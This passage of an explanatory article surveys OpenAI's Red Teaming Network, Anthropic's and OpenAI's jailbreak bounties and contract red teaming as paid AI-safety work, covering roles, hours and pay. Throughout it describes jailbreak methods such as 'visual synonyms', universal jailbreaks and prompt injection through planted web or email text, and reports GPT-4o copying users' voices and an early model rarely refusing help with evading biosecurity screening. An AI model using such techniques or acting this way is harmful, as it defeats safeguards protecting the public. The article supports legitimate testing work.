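# The OpenAI Red Teaming Network as a Part-Time Route into AI Safety Work

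## What is the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, and can one still join?

The OpenAI Red Teaming Network is a pool of outside experts whom OpenAI can call on to test its AI models for dangers and failures. OpenAI announced it on 19 September 2023, invited applications from people in fields from chemistry to child safety, and stopped taking applications on 1 December that year. Members keep their ordinary jobs and work for OpenAI on individual projects, sometimes for only a few hours a year. OpenAI pays them for that time.

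The network appeals to people who want to do some work in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, without changing careers. But it has a weakness as a form of scrutiny, because OpenAI picks the testers, decides what they get to see and binds them to confidentiality. Applications are closed, and there is no public sign of a new round.

### What red teaming means

The term "red teaming" comes from cybersecurity, where a red team stages a realistic attack on a system to find its weak points before a real adversary does. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Its paper *What is Red Teaming?* describes AI red teaming as a structured process of probing systems and products for harmful abilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. A red teamer deliberately tries to get a model to do what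 it should not, or to find out whether it can do something dangerous at all. Much of the effort goes into testing the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from causing harm. A trick that gets past them is called a jailbreak.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from the company's history. Testers of the image generator DALL-E found "visual synonyms", substitute terms that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it replied. The voice problem could occur without an attacker. In the OpenAI talk *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's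 work on outside assessments, said that red teaming covers ordinary use that goes wrong as well as deliberate misuse.

OpenAI organises the work in campaigns, which are red teaming projects with a set scope, such as a particular model, product or area of concern. OpenAI's staff decide which risks matter most and what sort of people could test them. They choose which version of the model testers get, which may be an early one with few safeguards or the finished product. They also supply an interface, instructions and usually a set format for recording results. Afterwards they sort the findings and, where they can, turn them into automated tests to run on later models. OpenAI publishes some findings in a system card, the report on testing that a developer releases with a model.

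The Network exists to supply external red teamers, people outside OpenAI who do this testing at its invitation. OpenAI also has red teamers on staff. It may use them early on, to give outsiders a starting point, or where legal problems and trade secrets make it impractical to bring outsiders in.

### Red teamers, subject experts and assessors

Companies use the phrase "red teaming" loosely, as OpenAI admitted in 2023. In a footnote to its call for the Network, OpenAI listed several different activities that had gone by that name, from exploring what a model can do to rating how serious a known weakness is. It wrote that it was working towards clearer terms, especially to avoid "false assurances". The worry is reasonable, because if a company announces that experts red teamed its model, a reader cannot tell whether those experts attacked the filters, judged the model's chemistry or checked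 the company's safety claims.

Two years later, OpenAI defined red teaming more precisely in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). There it means stress-testing particular safeguards in detail to see whether they hold, and producing data for later evaluations.

In what OpenAI calls subject-matter expert probing, experts assess how capable a model is in their own field. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. The experts worked through biological scenarios they had devised and scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice.

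The expert's part can be much smaller than that. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI prompted the image generator for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a beginner make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to check them. The expert judged a limited number accurate enough to be potentially helpful. OpenAI then set its precautions as if the model had high capability in biology, according to its *System Card* (2026).

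In a third-party assessment, an outside organisation uses its own methods to check a developer's safety claims. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent example. SecureBio, which tests models for their potential to assist biological misuse, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the public did. It received several versions with different safeguards switched off. One early version, which lacked the outer layer of biological filters, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, and it refused less often than earlier models had in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused all along. In November 2026, OpenAI also started a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire,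 METR and Transluce, carry out assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the rules for the pilot.

The Network belongs on the red teaming side of this division, but the distinction from expert probing has never been very clear. As late as November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues described scientists evaluating how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, and counted this as external red teaming. A year later, OpenAI would probably have called it expert probing. A chemist in the Network might well get either kind of task.

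### Before the Network

OpenAI has used external red teamers for its major releases since DALL-E 2 in 2022. That August it began recruiting for GPT-4. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI brought in 41 researchers and industry professionals, chosen for their earlier research or experience. Most came from fields such as fairness, alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), disinformation, chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI gave them access over several rounds, first to early versions of the model and then to versions with safeguards still in development.

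Among other things, they discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in schemes such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. That prompted OpenAI to study whether one model could disguise a text and another recover it. OpenAI reduced many, but not all, of the risks the group identified, and did not present the exercise as a comprehensive evaluation.

A company that releases models often and recruits red teamers separately for each one has to find and vet a new group every time. The group also arrives shortly before launch, when there is least time to act on any problems it finds. OpenAI set up the Network as an alternative to these one-off selections, so that it could call on people it had already chosen, according to their expertise, during a model's development or after its release. OpenAI also wanted members to discuss methods and findings with one another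 between campaigns, which a temporary group has little chance to do. It described the Network as a complement to third-party audits.

### The call of September 2023

The news site SiliconANGLE covered the launch the same day in *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023), and the headline was fair. OpenAI listed 26 fields and said the list was not complete. It included chemistry, biology, physics, anthropology, economics, law, finance, education, healthcare, child safety, linguistics, persuasion and steganography (hiding messages inside other material). Only a few of the fields, such as computer science, alignment and cybersecurity, are close to the work of an AI company.

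Applicants did not need experience with AI systems or language models. The selection criteria included technical ability but marked it "not required". OpenAI wanted demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, a passion for making AI safer and no conflicts of interest. It also favoured a spread of backgrounds and countries, people from under-represented groups and speakers of more than one language. Besides being fairer, this spread improves the testing, because a tester who knows a region's politics or culture can recognise a harmful answer that an engineer in California would miss.

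The criterion about conflicts of interest may have been the most awkward for working professionals, because OpenAI did not define it in the call and the people best qualified to test a model often have a stake in the field. Ahmad and colleagues later acknowledged that red teamers often have research interests or other stakes, and that early access to a model can give them an unfair advantage in research or business.

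OpenAI wrote that the time commitment could be as little as 5 to 10 hours a year, and encouraged people to apply even if they could spare only 5. A few hours' work can still be useful because one good test prompt can be the basis for many more. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts like those red teamers had written, and built automated tests from the result. A paediatrician or a tax lawyer could therefore do work worth paying for by contributing a dozen prompts that no engineer would have thought of.

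OpenAI offered to pay members for time spent on red teaming projects, but not for membership itself. Its call for applications did not give a rate. Members would work under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal confidential information, but they could still publish their own research and take other work.

Membership also did not guarantee any testing, so someone could in principle have joined in 2023 and never heard from OpenAI again. The company planned to choose members for each project by fit, and it warned them not to expect to test every new model. It also intended to emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns, which suggests that members who had already taken part might wait longer to be chosen again.

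OpenAI suggested that people who wanted to contribute without joining write tests for Evals, its open-source collection of evaluations. One sample measures how well one AI system can trick another into saying a secret word. OpenAI also suggested applying to its Researcher Access Program, which gives researchers credit to use its models.

### Whether one can still join

Applications closed on 1 December 2023, and OpenAI aimed to answer applicants by the end of that month. In June 2026, an update to the announcement on its website still said that OpenAI "may re-open for future rounds in the near future". By 19 November 2026, the notice at the top gave only the closing date, though a line further down about reconsidering future openings remained. This change is too small to read much into. It matters more that OpenAI does not appear to have held a second round in the three years since applications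 closed.

The pool stayed in use after the form closed. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for early access to the company's next models. It listed the Network among OpenAI's existing means of testing, separately from testing organisations and the American and British AI safety institutes. In April 2025, OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a disclosure filed with a reporting scheme on the OECD's website, again described the Network in the present tense.

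The latest public document describing members' work seems to be OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (30 September 2025). Sora 2 generates video with sound. Testers from the Network tried to make it produce forbidden material, including sexual content, extremism, self-harm and political persuasion. They also uploaded material that broke the rules and tried to jailbreak the safety systems. OpenAI used their findings to adjust its prompt filters, its blocklists and the thresholds of its automated classifiers.

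OpenAI does not seem to have published the number of people in the Network. After describing the Network in its G7 report, OpenAI gave the example of GPT-4o, which was tested by more than 100 external red teamers who together spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. OpenAI did not state how many of these testers, if any, came from the Network, so the figure does not show the Network's size.

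There is very little evidence about the Network for 2026. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 includes the bioweapons expert's verdict but does not mention the Network, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) does not mention outside testers at all. Both are short documents about image generators, so these omissions are weak evidence that the pool has lapsed. OpenAI has not announced that it closed the Network, and it may still be calling on the people it chose in 2023 for campaigns it has not described publicly.

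A further hint comes from a bug bounty that OpenAI opened in April 2026 on biological risks from its model GPT-5.5. A bug bounty pays for qualifying flaws, not hours worked. The target was a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), invitations would go to "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" as well as to new applicants. Some people on that list may be Network members, but the description also fits many other specialists. OpenAI has since extended the programme to newer models, with rolling applications. It had already launched a separate bounty for safety and abuse problems, open to the public, in March 2026.

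## What do members do, what are they paid, and where has it led?

Members of the Network spend most of their paid time writing prompts, studying the answers and recording what went wrong. OpenAI's November 2024 white paper is still the fullest public account of how the company organises that work. For example, when testers examined GPT-4o earlier that year, one of their findings led to a permanent filter in the product.

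### One campaign from start to finish

A campaign begins with threat modelling, in which OpenAI's staff work out who might misuse a model, who might be harmed by its mistakes, and how. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answers guide the choice of testers. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the chance that the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and bias, which called for different testers. GPT-4o's main new feature was speech, so it was useful to have testers with a range of accents and languages.

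Every version of the model that OpenAI could give testers has drawbacks. An early model without safeguards can reveal dangerous abilities, but it is awkward to use, and some of its problems will be gone by release. Testing the finished product shows exactly what users face, but by then they are already using it.

OpenAI covered most of that range with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes four phases of testing between early March and late June. Ten people tested an early version, one exchange at a time. Thirty tested a version with its first safeguards, and 65 then held longer conversations with improved versions. In the last phase, 65 people talked to near-final versions in real time through the iPhone app. The four phases had 170 places for "more than 100" people, so some of them probably took part more than once.

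OpenAI often lets testers explore freely when it wants to discover new risks, but it may set the topic, the imagined attacker and the form of the report when it wants to check a known one. A platform built for testing can show several answers to one prompt side by side, while the ordinary app shows what a customer would see. For each finding, a tester typically submits the prompt and the answer, a category, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and notes explaining how they chose that level. The notes are useful because testers from different fields, such as linguists and chemists, may mean different things by "high".

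OpenAI published a recording in which GPT-4o bursts out with "No!" and then continues in a voice that resembles the tester's. After a red teaming campaign, staff have to decide whether each finding breaks an existing policy, needs a new one or calls for a change in the model's behaviour. The voice imitation had an obvious link to fraud, but it was also not how an assistant should behave.

To address this, OpenAI trained the model to use preset voices made with actors. It also added a classifier, a separate program that checks the voice during the conversation and blocks the output if it strays from the preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 95% of its alarms were correct. OpenAI acknowledged that the model itself still had the weakness.

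OpenAI used both the testers' reports and their voice recordings when it built automated tests. It reused the recordings to check that GPT-4o and its safeguards worked for people with different voices and accents.

### Network members at work on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how 16 members of the Network, each with a PhD relevant to biosafety, tested ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. They used an early version of the product and tried to get past its biological safeguards. Each member chose a scoring sheet for one kind of risk and tried to score as highly as possible.

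The members sent in 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and flagged another 69 for review, including 25 where the system was needlessly cautious. Of these 179, only 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or judged the content allowed on review. Each person averaged about eleven submissions and one serious result, so a member can expect most of their attempts to produce nothing alarming.

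All 16 had taken part in earlier biosafety campaigns, although OpenAI had said in 2023 that it would emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns. In this field at least, members who have already been called on probably have a better chance of more work than those still waiting for their first call.

Experienced red teamers from the Network who had no biosafety background instead helped OpenAI try out the method for a study of whether ChatGPT agent would help a novice with dangerous biology. They spent at least a day getting used to the product, then took two one-hour quizzes, one with its help and one without. For the main study, OpenAI used contractors from an outside vendor. OpenAI also used two days of red teaming traffic to check whether its enforcement system would detect the testers. The system detected them, and staff banned their accounts after reviewing them.

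### Hours and pay

The only published hourly rate comes from the group that tested GPT-4, before the Network existed. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, reported for the Financial Times that OpenAI had hired about 50 academics and experts, while the Frontier Model Forum put the number at 41. Each worked 10 to 40 hours over several months. Most of those she interviewed earned roughly $100 an hour, or $1,000 to $4,000 in total.

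OpenAI has not published a rate for the Network. If it pays the same $100 an hour, a member who works the 5 to 10 hours a year mentioned in the open call would earn $500 to $1,000, but only in years when OpenAI gives them work.

Later campaigns have involved many more people, but not many more hours per person. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts. That averages about 12 hours each, or about $1,250 at the old GPT-4 rate, although the hours were probably spread unevenly. In one GPT-5 campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security compared GPT-5's reasoning model with an older one, o3, without knowing which was which. They judged the newer model safer 65% of the time. OpenAI does not name the Network in the system card's red teaming chapter, so it is unclear how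 many of the 400 were members.

Even less information is available for the current generation. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" but does not give the number of testers or mention the Network.

OpenAI's advertisement for a full-time *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* offers $158,400 to $320,000 a year plus equity. The salary alone works out at about $79 to $160 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. The GPT-4 testers' $100 an hour was therefore a respectable rate, and members earn little because they work few hours.

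### Is it a side door into safety work?

Since the pay is modest, testers need other reasons to join. A professional can keep their job while seeing a model early, meeting the staff who run the testing and perhaps getting a credit in a system card. That sounds like an indirect route into AI safety for someone who wants to move into the field later.

Career advisers have said little about the Network, but some of their advice supports using it as a part-time route into AI safety work. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact, covers management and operations jobs, not testing. It says that AI safety employers often turn down experienced applicants who know too little about the field. Outsiders have few ways to practise and show good judgement about AI safety, so employers often rely on trusted referrals and people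 they have met at conferences. 80,000 Hours adds that busy professionals often need a way to learn about the field and make connections in a few hours, not a few weeks. A red teaming campaign takes little more than a few hours and puts the tester in touch with people who work on safety.

A sceptic might not put too much weight on this, because a dozen hours of testing one company's model teaches a tester only a little about the field and gives staff little time to get to know them well enough to recommend them. 80,000 Hours also notes that managers are at a disadvantage because, unlike researchers, they cannot easily point to tangible outputs. Testers under an NDA have a similar problem, since their best work may be a finding they cannot describe.

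The careers of individual testers give some evidence, though most who have spoken publicly tested GPT-4 before the Network existed. One of them, Paul Röttger, was studying the detection of online hate speech for a PhD at Oxford. According to Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, he was also chief technology officer and co-founder of Rewire, which made an AI tool for detecting toxic content, when OpenAI approached him in autumn 2022. The testing was close to his existing work. He asked GPT-4 for extremist, violent and self-harm material, reported when it complied, and tried the same prompts again after OpenAI made changes.

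Heather Frase was a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with a background in operational tests of major defence systems. As a red teamer, she examined whether GPT-4 could help criminals. CSET publicised her role and her proposal for a public ledger of incidents involving language models. The role gave her an occasion to argue for the ledger, but she already worked in AI policy.

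Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester who was already interested in AI and drug design, tested GPT-4 on chemistry. In 2023 an "A. White", very probably the same person, co-wrote a paper on WikiCrow, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that automatically summarises scientific knowledge. OpenAI cited the paper in the GPT-4o system card. His early experience of GPT-4 may have encouraged that work, but so may his earlier research, and WikiCrow is AI for science, not AI safety.

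Torin van den Bulk is the only one of the four with a public link to the Network itself. *OpenAI*, a case study by van den Bulk's employer, the security company ControlPlane, lists testing on GPT-4o, Operator, o3-mini and Deep Research. OpenAI credited this work in its system cards. So repeat calls do happen outside biology, and a member can use the work to build a reputation. But van den Bulk was working in security, and the case study ends by promoting ControlPlane's AI security services. Most of the improvements it lists are OpenAI's results for whole campaigns, so they do not show how much any one tester contributed.

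In all four cases, the expertise came before the invitation. No public account seems to exist of a Network member who got a full-time safety job because of the testing. That is weak evidence that the testing doesn't lead to such jobs, because OpenAI has not published a list of members and people rarely explain in public why an employer chose them.

For the biosafety job, OpenAI wants at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It lists biological red teaming as one of several suitable kinds of experience, and red teaming of AI models as "nice to have". These criteria suggest that a few campaigns for the Network could strengthen an application from a biosecurity expert with ten years' experience, but could not make up the shortfall for someone with two.

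A more likely reward for good testing is an invitation to do more of it. OpenAI brought back the same biosafety specialists to test ChatGPT agent. It also promised to invite vetted biological red teamers to its July 2025 bounty on that product, and later made the same promise for GPT-5.5.

### Distress and early access

Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an attacker and handling harmful material can make testers less productive or harm them psychologically. They are especially concerned about people from marginalised groups, and they call for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. OpenAI's call for members promised payment but did not mention mental health support.

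The targets of an insult are often best placed to recognise it. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester of GPT-4, told Murgia that the model sometimes gave prejudiced answers about particular groups. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who is queer, tried hard to get GPT-4 to recommend conversion therapy, but the model resisted. A member who does this for ten hours a year has less exposure to offensive material than a full-time moderator, but may have no colleagues nearby who do the same work and can talk about it.

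White's case shows how early access can give a researcher an unfair advantage. He could explore GPT-4's uses in chemistry months before other chemists, and the University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* described his access as "privileged". A researcher in that position can plan projects around the model without revealing anything confidential. Ahmad and colleagues write that the issue "needs addressing" but propose no remedy.

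### How much can automated testing replace?

OpenAI has been trying to automate red teaming for years. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explained that automated attackers could produce many examples but tended to repeat known tricks or invent new ones that failed. Its researchers therefore trained an attacking model with rewards for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attempts.

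By July 2026 OpenAI had a much stronger attacker, a model described in *GPT-Red* (2026). It learned by playing against other models, earning rewards for making them fail while they earned rewards for resisting and finishing their tasks. OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material such as a web page or an email so that an AI agent will follow them. In the same set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% and the humans in 13%. An early version also discovered a class of attack that OpenAI considered novel, which is evidence against the old complaint that machines only repeat known tricks.

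Automation is bad news for a member whose main skill is getting round safeguards. For the fixed jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used prompts that people might once have written but that came from attacking models such as GPT-Red. Automation can also help testers by reducing the time they spend reading disturbing material.

But the contest between GPT-Red and the humans measured only part of what red teamers do. Both sides had a goal set in advance, and it was clear when an attack had worked. Nobody had asked GPT-4o's testers to make it copy their voices. Other problems are hard to recognise without relevant knowledge. Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi and found that it made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi. An automated system can generate thousands of Farsi questions, but someone still has to check which answers are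 true.

Ahmad and colleagues expected that as models reason better about advanced subjects, people will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is. OpenAI will therefore probably call on fewer generalists and more specialists with deep experience, such as the biosafety group that tested ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI still treats human testing as necessary. In July 2026 it said it would continue to use human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red, though it called human testing alone "difficult to scale". The duties in its advertisement for a biosafety specialist include finding new outside experts to work with and reviewing reports that require a biologist's judgement.

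## How do Anthropic's bug bounties and other paid testing compare?

OpenAI pays members of the Network for their time, but someone who enters a bug bounty can work for weeks and earn nothing. Anthropic has run several bounties since 2024, and the details it published about one of them show that the average entrant earned very little.

### Paying for results

A company that pays testers by the hour bears the risk that they will find nothing. A bounty shifts that risk to the testers. The company benefits even if they find nothing, because a long, unsuccessful search by skilled people is evidence that its safeguards work, and it pays little for the search.

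A tester who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, as most of the GPT-4 testers Murgia interviewed did, would need about an 11% chance of winning a single $15,000 bounty to earn as much on average from 16 hours' work. That might be a reasonable bet for an experienced jailbreaker, but probably not for a paediatrician who has never attacked a model.

Bounties also reward a narrower set of skills. In a bounty for universal jailbreaks, the company has already chosen the forbidden questions and how to grade the answers, so entrants only have to get past the safeguards. Such a bounty would not have paid a tester for noticing that GPT-4o copied voices.

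Until recently, many companies did not pay for jailbreaks. In Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said that many developers' bounties "specifically exclude jailbreaks", and that people broadly accepted that every model in use could be jailbroken to some extent. A company that rewarded every jailbreak would therefore have to pay for a great many. Anthropic limited its new rewards to universal jailbreaks, so getting a model to give out credit card details once, in a way nobody could repeat, would not qualify.

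### Anthropic's invitation-only test

Anthropic already had an invitation-only bug bounty for its released models, run with HackerOne, a company that manages such programs. In August 2024 it added one for safeguards it had not yet released, with a top reward of $15,000, according to *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Anthropic invited applications from experienced AI security researchers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks.

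*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their task was to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. A shorter account on Anthropic's website, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 183 people took an active part over two months.

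Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no participant got more than six answers.

Anthropic's headline figure of over 3,000 hours works out to about 16 hours per active participant. Sharma and colleagues' mean estimate from usage logs was higher, at 4,720 hours, or about 26 per participant. Both averages are well above the Network's minimum for a whole year.

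Some participants may still have earned something, because the researchers tied pay to success rate. It is unclear how much a partial success paid.

One report initially looked like a winner, but the researchers found that a setup mistake had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier flagged an answer. They did not count the result as a universal jailbreak, since the classifier itself had worked, but they cited the flaw as a reason to test the surrounding infrastructure too. A tester paid by the hour would have earned the same for this discovery as for any other.

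### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a test to the public for a week. Entrants had to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but two days in it offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answered and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

The safeguards held for the first five days. Over the last two, four entrants passed every level, and one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used a method that Anthropic judged universal. Valen Tagliabue won the prize for passing all the levels first. Anthropic also paid the other two entrants $25,000 in total, although they had not qualified for a prize, which brought the full payout to $55,000.

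Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. The payout averaged $162 per participant for about 11 hours, or just under $15 an hour. At $100 an hour, the same testing would have cost Anthropic $370,000. Four entrants took all the money, and the other 335 got nothing. The true average may be even lower, because Anthropic's chart of results gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first level, and the count may leave out those who failed it.

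Winning also depended on an automated grader. Anthropic had Claude compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards and decide whether it contained enough of the same detail. The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that fixing the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. It regraded the work of two people who had stopped one level short, and the number of winners stayed at four.

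A real attacker would have had a harder time than the entrants. Entrants learned from the grader at once whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

The winners got publicity that members of the Network rarely get. Anthropic published their names, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* quoted Asanova about the experience. For someone trying to move into AI safety, a public win could be worth more than the prize money.

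### Higher rewards and harder targets

Anthropic (2025) ran the next round in May, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It brought back researchers from the 2024 programme and also let new ones apply. When the round ended, Anthropic moved the participants to another invitation-only programme, for Claude Opus 4 and later safety systems, and continued to take applications. As with OpenAI's biosafety testers, people already in the programme had the best chance of more work.

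*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time testers found four universal jailbreaks against the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, taking an average of 27 hours each by their own estimate. If each of those testers earned the full $25,000, they made over $900 an hour, not counting the hours of everyone who failed.

Testers found only one universal jailbreak against a stronger system on Claude Opus 4, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty found one against the next version, though experts working outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The newest system in the paper withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the comparison is rough because the systems received different amounts of testing. Still, a newcomer in 2026 probably faces a much harder task than the entrants of early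 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model without finding a universal jailbreak.

### Anthropic's programmes in late 2026

In November 2026, the *Safeguards* index in Anthropic's help centre still listed an article on a "Model Safety Bug Bounty Program", so the programme probably continues. The most recent maximum reward Anthropic announced for it appears to be $25,000, in May 2025. Anyone interested should check the current reward, and whether Anthropic is still inviting new people, before planning around it.

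Anthropic runs a separate public security bounty on HackerOne for flaws in its code and infrastructure. Under the May 2026 rules, jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false model output presented as fact) do not qualify, and Anthropic asks people to report them by email. Only the first person to report a security flaw gets a reward, and researchers must not disclose a flaw to anyone else until Anthropic gives written confirmation.

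Anthropic has also had a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. The form's help page, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, does not mention a reward.

Anthropic's newest programme, launched on HackerOne in July 2026, covers jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with dangerous cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic did not state a reward in the announcement, but it published a draft scale for rating such jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use in an attack and how easily attackers could learn of it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0, even if it is ingenious. A graded scale could make it easier to pay for partial success, but Anthropic has not tied payment to the scale.

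### OpenAI's public and private bounties

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty mostly suits security researchers. It accepts reports of attacks in which planted text takes over someone's AI agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of proprietary information, and ways of evading account bans.

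Jailbreaks are out of scope here too, as are complaints that a model was rude or gave out information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A doctor who noticed that ChatGPT often gave poor advice about a rare disease might struggle to meet that test, but the observation could be useful in a Network campaign.

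OpenAI runs private bounties for biological jailbreaks. In July 2025, it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several jailbreaks. OpenAI (2025) offered the same prizes for GPT-5 a month later. In April 2026, it cut the questions to five for GPT-5.5 and no longer listed the $10,000 prize. In all three rounds, it said it might make smaller awards for partial success at its discretion.

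In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into an ongoing private programme, the Bio Bounty, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. If finding a winning jailbreak took 100 hours, as it did for Claude Opus 4, the top reward would work out to $500 an hour. But a tester who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere would need a one-in-five chance of winning it to justify the time financially.

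Accepted applicants sign an NDA. Under the GPT-5.5 terms, the NDA covered prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications, so even a winner might have little to show a future employer.

From 28 July only GPT-5.6 was in scope, and OpenAI said it would tell its researchers about later changes. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so applicants should ask which model they would test.

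### Contract work

Contract red teaming offers a more predictable income than a bounty and more hours than the Network. Some advertised roles pay $50 to $80 an hour, which is less than the GPT-4 testers earned. At those rates, a contractor would have to work 625 to 1,000 hours to match a $50,000 bounty, but the pay would not depend on outperforming other testers.

For someone with a full-time job, the weekly commitment matters more than the rate, and it varies by contract. A 20-hour week would pay $1,000 to $1,600. That is at least as much as a Network member would earn in a year from 10 hours at the old GPT-4 rate, but the work would fill most evenings and part of the weekend. Contractors also do less exciting work than attacking models. Sharma and colleagues, for example, used outside contractors to supply harmless material that helped keep their classifiers from blocking innocent requests.

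The table compares the main options.

| Route | Who can enter | Time | Pay | Model access | Confidentiality | Work one can show | Open now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Red Teaming Network | Experts OpenAI has already selected | From 5 hours a year, when OpenAI calls | For time spent; rate unpublished | Early or finished models, depending on the campaign | NDA | Sometimes a credit in a system card | No |
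| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Invited jailbreak specialists | Up to the tester; averaged 16 to 26 hours in the first test | Up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2025 | Safeguards before release | No NDA mentioned in the announcements | Part in a published test; Anthropic named the winners of its public challenge | Still listed in November 2026; confirm with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme | Security researchers | Up to the tester | No amount announced | Released model | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch | Launched July 2026; confirm on HackerOne |
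| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone with a qualifying report | Up to the tester | For qualifying flaws | Released products | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch | Launched March 2026; confirm with OpenAI |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Vetted applicants | Up to the tester | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | The model in scope at the time | NDA | Little, because of the NDA | Rolling applications announced July 2026 |
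| Contract red teaming | People the employer hires | Weekly hours set by the contract | $50 to $80 an hour in some advertised roles | Depends on the client | Usually an NDA | A job title, if the contract allows | Depends on vacancies |

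## How much does OpenAI control what outside testers see and say?

OpenAI controls almost every stage of a Network member's work, from the invitation to what the public reads about it. It needs some of that control to test unreleased products. But outside organisations have negotiated rights that OpenAI has not announced for individual testers, so at least some of the limits on Network members are OpenAI's choice.

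### Who gets invited

OpenAI chooses which members to call on for each campaign, so it can pass over a harsh critic without giving a reason. Members who want more work also have an incentive to stay on good terms with the staff who assign it, even if nobody asks them to soften a report.

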